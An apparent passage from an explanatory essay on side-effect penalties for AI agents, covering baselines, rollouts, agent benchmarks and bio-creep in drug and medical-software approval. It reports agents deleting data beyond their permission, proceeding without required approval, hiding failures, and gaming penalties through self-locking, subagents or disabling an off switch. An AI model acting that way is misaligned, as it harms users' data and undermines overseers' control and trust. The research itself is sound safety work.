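On the first three tasks, little moved unless the agent moved it, so the starting state was nearly the same as the inaction baseline. The naive penalty then closely tracked the score and sometimes prevented more damage than attainable utility did. Once spawners kept changing the board, the naive agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. This is consistent with the sushi world, where a fixed starting state was also a poor baseline because other things were changing. But the two penalties also measure deviation differently. The naive one counts every changed cell equally, whether or not the agent could change it back, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the failure came from the baseline.

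The penalty remained sensitive to its settings. When Turner and colleagues raised the weight far enough, the agent stopped moving. Using four or eight extra goals did not bring the improvement they expected from their earlier work. Most of the tests used the same eight worlds in which the agents had trained, and side effects tended to increase when the agents trained in more worlds. Even so, for every number of worlds the researchers tried, agents with the worst version of the penalty caused fewer side effects than agents with no penalty.

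### Measuring the side effects of language-model agents

Language-model agents now work on real files, messages and databases, where they can easily cause side effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed reports of agents damaging people's files and found that 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Comparing the files with an earlier copy is therefore a much better way to find out what changed than asking the agent.

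Most recent tests of these agents compare the result with the starting state but also list the changes that the agent may make. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a starting state, a goal and a set of authorised "writes" (actions that change something). A program extracts every successful write from the record of the agent's actions and flags those outside the authorised set. If the user asks the agent to cancel one occurrence of a weekly meeting and it also cancels the whole series, the second cancellation is a side effect.

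Of 2,211 runs by 11 models, 15.2% contained at least one unauthorised write. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the models completed similar shares of the tasks. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both now have successors.

Much of the total depends on how the benchmark treats ambiguity. If a user asks the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" and there are two, the benchmark counts any write the agent makes before asking which one the user meant as a violation. Agents failed 38.8% of these ambiguous tasks, compared with 8.4% of the others. Three outside reviewers agreed with the benchmark on 72 of the 78 writes where they reached a clear majority, so the authorised sets are mostly reasonable but disputable. The result measures whether the agent exceeded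 its permission, not how much harm it did.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test for agents in customer-management software, similarly checks that the agent has reached the target state and that a separate protected state has not changed. An explicit list of permitted or protected items avoids the omelette problem, because the designer no longer has to balance the side effects a task requires against a general penalty. But someone has to write the list for each task, which is feasible for 201 office tasks and much harder for an assistant that does whatever its user asks.

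The starting state can also serve as the baseline for irreversible damage alone. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) loaded a fresh copy of a company database before each of 2,128 runs and compared it with the complete database saved afterwards, counting only irreversible changes outside the task's scope. In one task, the agent had to wait for a board to approve a change. Llama 3.3 70B went ahead without approval in 12 of 16 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 5 of 32. No model caused damage in every run of any task, so a single clean run is weak evidence of safety. Among 13 combinations of model and task that sometimes caused damage, one run would have missed it 80% of the time on average.

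Khurdi's method is closer to net encroachment, while SABENCH counts the steps, as summed encroachment does. If an agent cancels a meeting and then restores it exactly, comparing the first and last states shows no change, but the record of writes contains two unauthorised actions. The record is more informative if cancellation notices went out, and the final state matters more if nobody saw the change.

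Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, came closer to measuring reachability. They let six small models work on nine kinds of database, then tried to restore any lost data with each database's own recovery features. They counted only protected rows that were still missing as permanent loss. With the databases in their default configuration, permanent loss occurred in none of 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which automatically takes a snapshot before deleting a table, and in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. Whether a mistake has a lasting side effect can therefore depend on the database. The MySQL figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because the researchers had cleared the log that an administrator might have used to rebuild the data.

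The results also depended on which data counted as protected. In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. One task had told it to remove everything not on a list, which omitted the backup. When Kaya and colleagues counted only original rows, the highest rate of permanent loss for any database fell to 11%. A backup is redundant until somebody needs it, so a measure that ignores its loss would miss when the data became vulnerable.

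A starting-state baseline works in these tests mainly because little else in the test worlds changes. Khurdi had to exclude columns such as timestamps, which differ between runs whatever the agent does. In a working company, customers place orders and colleagues edit records while the agent runs, and simply comparing the database with its state that morning would count all of those changes as the agent's. An agent that also learned from this comparison could have a reason to block the orders, as in the sushi world. A log of who made each change solves much of the attribution problem, but it doesn't show what other people did because of the agent's actions.

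Researchers have returned to stepwise comparisons for deciding in advance whether to allow an action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable utility penalty to language-model agents, using a cautious action such as deferring or doing nothing as the baseline. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), a theoretical paper, proposes a charge for each action based on how much riskier it is than a safe default. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for deleting a table is recording the proposed deletion without carrying it out. A contract fixes these pairs in advance, so the agent's operator can't later choose the default that makes the charge smallest.

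Chen also addresses small steps directly. The charge for an action can depend on the total exposure so far, *E*, and on how much the action adds to it, Δ*E*:

charge = Φ(*E* + Δ*E*) − Φ(*E*)

Φ is a function that rises with total exposure, and the penalty for each action is the resulting change in Φ. Adding up the penalties for a series of actions cancels the intermediate terms, leaving only the difference between Φ at the end and Φ at the beginning. Suppose Φ is the square of the number of records deleted. Deleting ten at once incurs a penalty of 100, and deleting them one at a time incurs penalties of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which also add up to 100. Splitting the work therefore doesn't reduce the total penalty. The penalty grows with each further deletion, whereas under relative reachability it shrank with each further vase.

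This works only while someone keeps the running total. Chen's result applies within a defined unit, such as one company's actions of one type over a set period. If an operator could reset the total by opening a new session or passing half the deletions to a second agent, the penalty would be 50 instead of 100.

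## What a stepwise baseline leaves uncounted

A stepwise baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, much as the fence inspector compares this year's line only with last year's. A penalty using this baseline counts even the small changes that the inspector's allowance would permit. The penalty still misses losses if the designer exempts small ones or if an action's effects arrive after the comparison.

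### Thirty losses of 1%

Suppose an assistant takes 30 actions, each removing 1% of the options a person had at the start, and nothing else changes. The penalty at each step is the share of options lost, with a weight of 1 and no discounting of later penalties.

| Rule | Penalty for the first action | Penalty for the thirtieth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
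| Inaction, charged at every step | 0.01 | 0.30 | 4.65 |
| Stepwise inaction, ignoring changes under 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction, ignoring changes under 2% | 0 | 0.30 | 4.64 |

The stepwise total equals the person's net loss, which is the smallest sum the triangle inequality allows. The inaction total is larger because it counts the first loss thirty times and the last one once. If an assistant saved all thirty losses for the final step, its total would be 0.30 under either baseline, so applying the inaction penalty at every step gives an agent a reason to delay damage.

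The small steps go unpenalized because of the exemption. A designer might reasonably add one, for example because the estimate of each penalty is noisy. But an agent that learns from this rule can remove 30% of someone's options without penalty by doing it in thirty steps, while removing them all at once would incur a penalty of 0.30. With the inaction baseline, the same exemption lets the agent avoid only the first 0.01.

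Exemptions of this sort appear in proposals for real systems. In Chen's scheme, an action carries a charge only if it changes designated outside systems, such as ledgers or databases, in a way the agent can't reverse within time and cost limits set by contract. Thirty changes might each be reversible within those limits even though reversing all thirty would exceed them, and the running total would then include none of them.

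The total also depends on how the penalties are scaled. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline and usually divides each penalty by what the agent could currently achieve if it did nothing. In the example, the thirtieth loss then counts as 1/71 rather than 1/100, because 71% of the options remain before it, and the total rises to about 0.35. Each loss is still below 2%, so all of them would still be exempt.

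The example also assumes that the penalty tracks the person's options. Relative reachability and attainable utility track the agent's own options, on the theory that the two usually change together. Turner has acknowledged a limit to this, since a vase breaking on the other side of the planet would not affect the calculation of what the agent can achieve, whichever baseline the designer chose.

### Effects that arrive after the comparison

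Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later the vase is in the air, while in the baseline it is still in the agent's hand. The vase is intact in both cases, so a measure based only on its condition records no damage. At the next step the agent does nothing, and the baseline now starts from the falling vase. When the vase hits the ground, it breaks in the baseline as well, so the measure never records the damage the agent caused.

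A measure of what the agent could still achieve does better here. If the agent drops a vase that nobody can catch, every future with an intact vase becomes unreachable at the moment of release, so the penalty falls on the release. The measure fails when the agent could still prevent the harm but won't. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, it could still take the vase off, so the measure changes little, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage.

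Turner and colleagues calculated how large this error can be for an agent with an off switch. The agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within the first two steps, and the penalty depends on an extra goal that gives one point for every step the agent stays on. With their discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at the first step is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Doing nothing at the first step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the second. The one-step comparison therefore gives a penalty of only 1, although the real alternative to disabling the switch is shutdown, which is worth 0 points. The version of their agent that used this comparison failed the off-switch test.

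The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a forecast of what happens if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The designer runs one forecast from the present state and another from the stepwise baseline, and compares them. In the vase example, the first forecast ends with a broken vase and the second with an intact one, so the agent is penalized for putting the vase on the belt.

A forecast has to look far enough ahead. Turner and colleagues compared their forecasts at a single later step, which leaves out anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues, in their 2018 paper, instead averaged over all later steps, with weights that shrink with distance:

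*RV*(*s*ₜ) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵏ *V*(*s*ₜ₊ₖ)

Here *V* is the value of a state by whichever measure the designer uses, *s*ₜ₊ₖ is the forecast state *k* steps ahead, and *RV* is the rollout value. A permanent loss that begins *n* steps ahead counts for γⁿ of an immediate one. If γ is 0.99, a loss that begins 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a loss that begins 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1%. A slow harm can therefore fall below an exemption threshold even when the forecast is perfect.

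### The open door and the red light

Rollouts leave a gap that Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, illustrated with two examples. The first is the agent that must open its front door to go shopping. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, later set it out formally:

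1. The agent is in the house. If it does nothing, the door stays shut and the vase inside stays intact.
2. It opens the door. The rollout forecasts that wind will knock the vase over, so the agent incurs the penalty for a broken vase.
3. It is now outside with the door open. Doing nothing from here leads to a broken vase, so the broken vase is part of the new baseline.
4. It can walk on, which adds no penalty, or close the door, which saves the vase but doesn't cancel the earlier penalty.

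Suppose reaching the shop is worth 20, a broken vase subtracts 5, and stopping to close the door subtracts 1. Suppose also that the inaction baseline applies once, at the end of the trip.

| Baseline | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, counting only losses | 20 − 5 = 15 | 20 − 5 − 1 = 14 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, counting all changes | 20 − 5 = 15 | 20 − 5 − 1 − 5 = 9 |
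| Inaction | 20 − 5 = 15 | 20 − 1 = 19 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent's best choice is to leave the door open. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, closing the door to save the vase adds a second penalty, because it departs from a default in which the vase breaks. The inaction baseline still compares the outcome with a house where the door was never opened, so under that baseline the agent's best choice is to close the door.

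In the second example, an agent drives along a straight road to a destination. Once it accelerates, the car keeps moving at a constant speed if the agent does nothing. Ahead are a red light and a pedestrian crossing the road. The rollout at the start includes the collision, so the agent is penalised for accelerating. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so driving on incurs no further penalty and braking probably does. The inaction baseline instead compares the car with one that never left, which gives the agent a reason to stop at the light and then set off again.

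Both agents are penalized for harm they could still avert, and they get no credit for averting it. Lindner and colleagues trace a related fault to the forecast's assumption that the agent never acts again. An agent that jumps can't plan its landing, because the rollout assumes it does nothing once it is in the air. They suggest forecasting with the agent's actual policy instead. That would help an agent that plans its whole trip in advance, since opening the door would incur no penalty if the plan included closing it. But if the agent reconsidered once outside, the stepwise baseline would already include the broken vase, and the agent would again get no credit for closing the door.

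A bad default can also hide harm unrelated to delay. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car would then incur no penalty, because the crash in the baseline spills it too.

One reader of Krakovna's post asked whether the agent could compare the outcomes of braking and driving on with the current state, in which the pedestrian is alive. Turner replied that he liked the idea but that it gave the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. An agent that is running now would count being switched off as a large change. He suggested instead training a simple policy that does what normally happens, and using that policy as the baseline in place of doing nothing.

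### Letting the agent undo harm but not its task

Krakovna argued that the stepwise baseline involves a trade-off. It incorporates each result as soon as the agent produces it, which removes the agent's reason to undo the task but also its reason to undo harm. She proposed returning to the inaction baseline, which preserves both incentives, and using the task reward to specify which results the designer wants to keep.

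Her first repair is the continuing reward for a completed task, to which Lindner and colleagues objected. That reward also has to exceed the penalty. Suppose the agent earns one point for each step that the vase is intact. If the penalty for the rescued vase is 0.4 points per step, the agent gains 0.6 points per step by leaving the vase alone. If the designer triples the penalty's weight to prevent other damage, the penalty becomes 1.2 points per step and the agent does better to put the vase back.

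Lindner and colleagues propose drawing the distinction with a causal graph, a diagram of which conditions bring about which others. The agent would have to leave alone whatever follows from reaching the goal, such as the vase's survival, but could undo anything else, such as the open door. The method needs a correct graph and a task with a definite goal, and they leave tasks without such a goal as an open problem.

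### Whether restarts bring back the drift

Krakovna's second repair, for tasks where the designer can't rewrite the reward, restarts the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. In a comment under her post, she stressed that the new baseline is what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on, not the rewarded state itself, so it still includes other people's changes. After the agent takes the vase off the belt and collects its reward, the new baseline includes the rescued vase, and putting it back on the belt would count as damage.

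The 30-action example shows what this hybrid does to small losses. If a reward arrives after every *m* actions and the penalty applies at every step, the total is 0.15 × (*m* + 1).

| Restart | Total penalty | Largest deviation the agent ever shows |
|---|---|---|
| Never during the 30 actions | 4.65 | 30% |
| After every 10 actions | 1.65 | 10% |
| After every action | 0.30 | 1% |

The total never falls below 0.30, so restarts alone don't remove the penalty for direct losses. Drift returns in the last column, where the designer ignores deviations under 12%. An agent that restarts every ten actions can then remove 30% of the person's options without any penalty, and could keep going. Without restarts, the penalty would begin at the twelfth action. Frequent rewards therefore make the hybrid close to a stepwise baseline, which is why Krakovna limits it to tasks with sparse rewards and no extra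 points for partial progress.

Restarting the baseline also removes the incentive to undo earlier damage. Suppose a courier robot earns a reward at each of ten houses and leaves a gate open at the third. Until it collects the third reward, it has a reason to go back and shut the gate. Collecting that reward restarts the baseline, which then includes the open gate. Krakovna calls for rollouts, which forecast later effects, at every restart and at the end of the task, so that the robot at least incurs a penalty for sheep that will wander out later. But if the robot remembers the open gate when it reaches the fourth house, it still has no reason to go back. The robot also has some control over when the baseline restarts. If it collects a reward before an effect becomes visible, only the rollouts would reveal that effect.

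A safer design would separate the penalty for offsetting the task from the measure of all other changes. The designer could restart the baseline for the vase alone once the vase is safe, and continue to compare gates, doors and the rest of the surroundings with their state at the start. The designer would need to know what belongs to the task, as Lindner and colleagues' causal graph also requires.

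### Baselines that don't need a history

A program can calculate the stepwise baseline from the previous state without knowing how the agent got there. This is called the Markov property, and it is a practical advantage because standard reinforcement learning methods rely on it. An inaction baseline that runs from the start lacks this property, because the program has to know how many steps have passed. Krakovna suggested picking one state at random from those forecast under inaction and using it as the baseline throughout. Alternatively, the program could apply a single penalty at the beginning by running the agent's policy and the inaction policy for the same random number of steps and comparing the results. The second method requires a model of the consequences of every action, while the first needs only a model of doing nothing.

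Using a single sampled state as the baseline has a drawback that Krakovna leaves out of her summary. In the sushi world, a state from early in the forecast still has the dish on the belt. If the agent compares every later moment with that state, the customer's meal looks like damage, and the agent has the same reason to grab the sushi as it has with a starting-state baseline. Krakovna concluded that a version of the inaction baseline with the Markov property could meet all her criteria, given a well-designed task reward. In a changing world, that seems to be true of comparing two policies but not of using one fixed sample.

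*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, which appeared three months after the post, recommends running the baseline from the start. It replaces the penalty with a reward for remaining able to do possible later tasks, such as putting flowers in the vase. The agent's credit for each task depends on a comparison with a reference agent that has done nothing so far. If the agent needs *n* steps to complete the task and the reference agent needs *n*′, the credit is the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. The agent loses credit by doing worse than the reference agent but gains none by doing better, so it has no reason to take food from a customer who would have eaten it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues proved that, in worlds where every action has a predictable result, this removes the incentive to interfere.

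In gridworlds, the exact version of this method avoided both side effects and interference. Without the reference agent, it interfered with the sushi in every episode. A three-box puzzle was too large for the exact version, and a neural network approximation still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no such reward. None of these worlds contained a door to close or a rescued vase to put back, so the recommendation to start from the beginning rests on the argument from the door example rather than on a test.

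Chance makes the reference agent harder to define. Suppose a visitor walks in and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to leave the visitor alone in those cases and to keep the vase intact in the other 90%, which requires comparing what happens with what would have happened on the same occasion. A simulator can replay the same random events, but they don't see how to make this comparison outside a simulator. Lindner and colleagues favour comparing probabilities, an idea from Armstrong and Levinstein. An agent that raises the chance of a broken vase from 10% to 50% would incur a penalty for the increase, and random disturbances that affect both probabilities equally would not add to it. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of nobody who had built a penalty this way.

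### Agents that change the comparison

In response to Krakovna's post, Armstrong objected that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent. An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later. He had in mind an agent that gives up options it would never use, because the penalty depends on them.

Suppose a robot has to reach a blue button and is penalized for any change in how soon it could press a red one, which plays no part in its task. Being able to press the red button in *n* turns is worth 0.9ⁿ. The robot starts seven turns from the red button, and the blue button is three turns from the red one. Each step toward the blue button brings the robot closer to the red one than standing still would, and the penalties add up to 0.9³ − 0.9⁷, or about 0.25.

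Now suppose the robot first locks itself out of the red button until the eighth turn, which takes no time. The value falls from 0.9⁷ to 0.9⁸, a penalty of about 0.05. The walk then adds no penalty, because the robot would have to wait for the lock to open whether it moved or stood still. It ends up in the same place with a fifth of the penalty it would have incurred without the lock. When the lock opens, the robot is three turns from the red button, and that distance has not been counted in any comparison.

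Armstrong held that the other two baselines allow similar tricks. The follow-up post *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* attributes the problem to the measure of deviation rather than the baseline. Attainable utility depends on the best the agent could do with its available actions, so removing an action changes the measure. If a penalty doesn't depend on the agent's possible actions, the agent has no such reason to restrict them, even with a stepwise baseline. The post adds that this guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a designer can describe the same lock either as a missing action or as a fact about the world.

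Rohin Shah replied that a penalty like attainable utility normally gives a consistent agent, and that the inconsistency appears because the formal description of the world omits Armstrong's lock, which still affects the penalty. If the description includes the lock, the agent is consistent, but its reward now depends on whether it has locked itself, which no designer would want. Shah's point mostly renames the problem. Turner agreed that the other baselines have it too, and considered it central to measuring impact. He added that the restriction can sometimes be welcome, for instance if an agent gains a narrow ability suited to its task instead of general power.

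A commenter on the follow-up doubted that a robot could restrict itself without penalty, and pointed out that the trick depends on what calculates the penalty. If a separate program calculates it as though the robot still had all its original abilities, the lock doesn't change the penalty. This fixes the list of abilities at the start, as a survey fixes the line of the fence. It should work against a promise or a software lock, but it works less well if the robot has really broken its own legs, because the program would still count journeys that the robot can no longer make.

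An agent can also move its effects into the baseline by building something that acts for it. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong observed that the stepwise penalty is zero once such a "subagent" exists, since the subagent keeps acting whether or not its maker does. Suppose the assistant writes a script that removes 1% of the person's options at each of the next 30 steps. Without rollouts, launching the script might incur no penalty. With rollouts and a γ of 0.99, the launch would incur a penalty of about 0.26, close to the 0.30 penalty for doing the work directly.

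That answer depends on forecasting what the script will do. A subagent that responds to events is much harder to forecast, and Armstrong thought that a general method of recognising subagents might be impossible. He also argued that the penalty for creating a subagent must exceed the penalty for not creating one, because a subagent could control the measured quantities far more finely than its maker. The fault from the door example appears even with the simple script. If the assistant gets a chance to stop the script after the third step, the stepwise baseline already includes the other 27 losses, so the assistant would get no credit for preventing them.

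## Judging successive versions against the original, the latest or every earlier one

If a regulator approves each new drug because it is nearly as good as the last one, small losses in effectiveness can add up. After enough approvals, this "bio-creep" may leave patients taking a drug that barely works. Medical software can deteriorate in the same way, and faster, because a company can change a program every month but may need years to develop a drug.

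### Non-inferiority trials

When a treatment already prevents death or serious illness, it is usually unethical to give half the patients in a trial a placebo. Researchers instead compare the new treatment with the existing one, the "active comparator". In a non-inferiority trial, they only have to show that the new treatment is not worse than the comparator by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The treatment passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference, usually a 95% interval, stays inside the margin. Doctors may accept a small loss of effect in return for fewer side effects or a lower price.

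Fleming (2007), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, derives a margin for bivalirudin, a blood thinner for patients whose blocked heart arteries need opening. In earlier trials, patients who went without the standard drugs had 1.82 times the odds of death, a heart attack or another urgent procedure, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.40 to 2.32. A cautious regulator takes the low end, 1.40, as the benefit of the standard drugs and requires bivalirudin to preserve at least half of it. Half of 1.40 on a logarithmic scale is its square root, so the margin is 1.19 by Fleming's figures. In a trial of nearly 6,000 patients, those on bivalirudin had 1.09 times the odds of those on the standard drugs, with an interval of 0.90 to 1.32. The estimate is below the margin but the top of the interval is above it, so the trial did not establish non-inferiority.

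With a loose margin, a drug can pass even when the trial shows it is worse. Fleming describes a trial in patients with fever and very few white blood cells, in which the antifungal voriconazole succeeded in 23.7% of patients and its comparator in 30.1%. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 12 points worse to 0.1 points worse. With a margin of 15 points, voriconazole would have passed and could have become the comparator for the next antifungal. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found the evidence inadequate in 2001. The chain of comparisons also had a weak start, because its first drug was approved in the 1970s on trials with fewer than 100 patients.

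If each drug has to preserve only half the benefit of the one before, the losses compound, as they did when the fence rule used a percentage. If the first drug prevents 40 deaths per 1,000 patients, the fourth has to prevent only 5. If every drug has to preserve half of the first drug's benefit, each later drug has to prevent at least 20. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine drugs, recommends a related safeguard, which is to base margins at least partly on trials that tested the comparator against a placebo, not just against another drug.

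Bio-creep is also a risk for devices. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns about companies that test each generation of stents or artificial valves only against earlier generations. The margins in the trials it reviewed often let the relative risk rise by more than half, yet many of the trials offered patients no clear advantage in return.

### A simulation of eleven trials in a row

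Researchers can't easily observe how often such a chain ends in a useless drug, because nobody runs the placebo trial that would reveal it. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated the chain instead. Each repetition began with a placebo-controlled trial, in which patients on placebo had 1.5 times the event rate of those on the first drug. This ratio is the hazard ratio, and here a higher one means a better drug. An event could be a death or a relapse.

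Ten non-inferiority trials of new drugs followed, with 500 patients on each treatment. A new drug had to preserve at least half of the comparator's estimated benefit. In the main simulations, it became the next comparator only if its estimated benefit was larger than the comparator's, a rule that gives some protection against creep. Everson-Stewart and Emerson drew the new drugs' true effects from nine different distributions and repeated each setting 1,000 times. They called a drug ineffective if its true hazard ratio was 1.10 or less, and harmful if it was below 1.

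The table gives the share of repetitions in which at least one ineffective drug won approval. It covers the worst of the nine distributions, where the typical new drug had a hazard ratio of only 1.17.

| Effect of a given drug from trial to trial | Trials that stopped at 100 events | Trials that stopped at 500 events |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Varied at random | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| Declined steadily | 16.3% | 10.2% |

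When effects were constant, bio-creep was rare, with rates of 1.1% or less for seven of the nine distributions even in the smaller trials. To simulate a decline, Everson-Stewart and Emerson assumed that the drugs worked in 95% of patients in the first trial, 90% in the second and so on down to 45% in the last. This could happen if patients who respond well to an existing drug stop volunteering for trials.

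Larger trials helped much less when effects declined. The regulator adds the new drug's measured difference from the comparator to the benefit the comparator showed in the past. By the eleventh trial, the first drug's benefit has fallen to less than half of what it was. A drug with no effect is then worse than the first drug by less than half of the old benefit, which is within the margin. A larger trial measures the difference between the new drug and the comparator more precisely, but the error is in the historical figure. Fleming gives the example of an antibiotic tested against vancomycin where many infections have become resistant to vancomycin, so the two drugs may perform equally well because neither works.

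Ignoring the uncertainty in the comparator's benefit was far more damaging. In the worst setting, ineffective drugs were approved in 48% of repetitions and harmful ones in 36%. A later drug's benefit over placebo is estimated from one comparison per link in the chain, so the errors accumulate. With 100 events, each comparison has a standard error of about 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. After five links the standard error is about 0.45, which is more than the first drug's benefit of 0.41. A regulator who treats such an estimate as exact will approve drugs because of random error.

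The rate can exceed 16.3%, a figure that assumes companies keep drawing new drugs from the same pool. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also tried centring the new drugs slightly below the current comparator, as might happen if companies imitate whatever is on the market. In one declining setting, this raised the rate from zero to 23.3%, even though the regulator allowed for uncertainty correctly. When the regulator ignored uncertainty, the rate was 44.0%.

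A mistake in the first trial affects every later one. In one simulated setting where effects declined, 19 of the 1,000 chains included an ineffective drug. The first drug's estimated hazard ratio averaged about 1.93 in those chains and 1.74 in the others. If the true ratio is 1.5, a drug that preserves exactly half the benefit has a ratio of 1.22. If the regulator believes the ratio is 1.93, it allows a new drug to be worse than the first by a factor of √1.93, or 1.39. The new drug's true ratio could then be as low as 1.08, which is ineffective by the simulation's definition. The estimated benefits of the second and third drugs include the same overestimate.

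Even the average of 1.74 is too high for a drug whose true ratio was at most 1.5, probably because a chain continued only if the first trial succeeded. With 100 events, a drug this good would reach statistical significance only about half the time, in trials where chance made it look better than it was. Real drugs are selected as comparators in a similar way, so repeating the first placebo trial, where that is ethical, may help more than enlarging the tenth non-inferiority trial.

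A company might compare its new drug with whichever approved drug is easiest to match. Everson-Stewart and Emerson tested this by choosing the comparator that gave a useless drug its best chance of approval, and found that it made almost no difference when drug effects were constant. The comparator most likely to get a useless drug approved would be a weak one with an overestimated benefit, but nobody can identify such a drug from the estimate alone.

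### Evidence from real trials

Everson-Stewart and Emerson assumed how good new drugs are, and that assumption matters a great deal. In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) took the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials and simulated each trial 10,000 times. They estimated how often a treatment that passed would be worse than its comparator. If 69% of the candidates were worse to begin with, then in the median trial 56% of those that passed were worse. The trials filtered out some inferior treatments, but most didn't filter out enough to prevent an average decline.

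If only half the candidates were worse to begin with, the average share among those that passed fell to 36%. That may be nearer the truth. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, obtained results for 63 of 74 completed trials from public registers. They found that new treatments did better than their comparators on average, and concluded that bio-creep was not imminent on average. But an average across medicine can conceal a decline in one field. Fleming worries most about ear infections, sinusitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. The FDA approved more than a dozen antibiotics for each of these through generations of non-inferiority trials. Fleming fears that the drugs may not help such patients at all, though a count of approvals can't establish that.

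The statistical method also affects the risk. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) explains that the traditional form of the method in the eleven-trial simulation controls false approvals only if the comparator's effect is constant. A fixed margin, such as Fleming's 1.19, allows for some change in that effect. Everson-Stewart and Emerson likewise expected a more cautious margin to reduce bio-creep, but also to reject more good drugs.

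Sometimes researchers can avoid comparing each version only with the one before it. To find the shortest effective course of a drug, they could compare 14 days with 12, then 12 with 10, then 10 with 8, but might lose a little effectiveness at each stage. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* instead tests all the durations in one trial, so researchers can compare the eight-day course directly with the original 14-day course. This works only if researchers know all the candidates in advance, which they seldom do for drugs and almost never do for software.

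### Four policies for software updates

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies programs that help diagnose disease and that a developer keeps retraining on new data. It judges each version by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update is acceptable compared with another version if it is within the margin on both measures and better on at least one. This rule is stricter than an ordinary non-inferiority trial, which a slightly worse drug can pass without being better at anything.

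| Policy | What a new version must be acceptable against | Limit on mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The original version | 5% risk of error in each test |
| Reset | The version now in use | 5% risk of error in each test |
| BAC (bad approval count) | Every version approved so far | A cap on the expected number of bad approvals over a set period |
| BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) | Every version approved so far | A similar cap that rises when the developer delivers proven improvements |

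A bad approval here means approving a version that is actually unacceptable compared with at least one version approved earlier. In the simulations, BAC kept the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. The window applies only to counting bad approvals, and a new version is still compared with versions approved before the window began.

BABR divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new "benchmarks", which are approved versions that have proved better than the previous benchmark. Dividing by the number of approvals would be easy to exploit, because a developer could collect approvals without improving anything by switching back and forth between two versions, each acceptable compared with the other.

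### Where the latest version is a poor comparator

Feng and colleagues first simulated a developer whose updates slowly made the program worse. The margin was 0.05 on both measures. Each update was 0.025 worse than the current version on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. The table shows such a program's scores, starting at 0.8 on both measures.

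| Update | Sensitivity | Specificity | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8000 | 0.8000 | | |
| 1 | 0.7750 | 0.8125 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 2 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 | Acceptable | Worse on both |
| 3 | 0.7625 | 0.8000 | Acceptable | Worse on one, equal on the other |
| 4 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 | Acceptable | Worse on both |
| 10 | 0.7375 | 0.7375 | Acceptable | Worse on both, and beyond the margin |

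Both measures fall by 0.0125 every two updates, although each update uses only half the margin. The Reset policy allows this even with perfect measurements. It can happen without the developer intending it. For example, a company might simplify its program to use fewer measurements, then retune it to recover the lost sensitivity at the expense of some specificity.

Over 200 time steps, Reset approved an average of about nine updates. Sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 and specificity from 0.787 to 0.719. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, the final version would miss 73 more than the original. More powerful tests would have made the decline worse, because most of the proposed updates met Reset's standard and were rejected only for lack of data. Baseline, BAC and BABR each approved about one update, the only one that the table shows as acceptable against the original.

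### Where the original is a poor comparator

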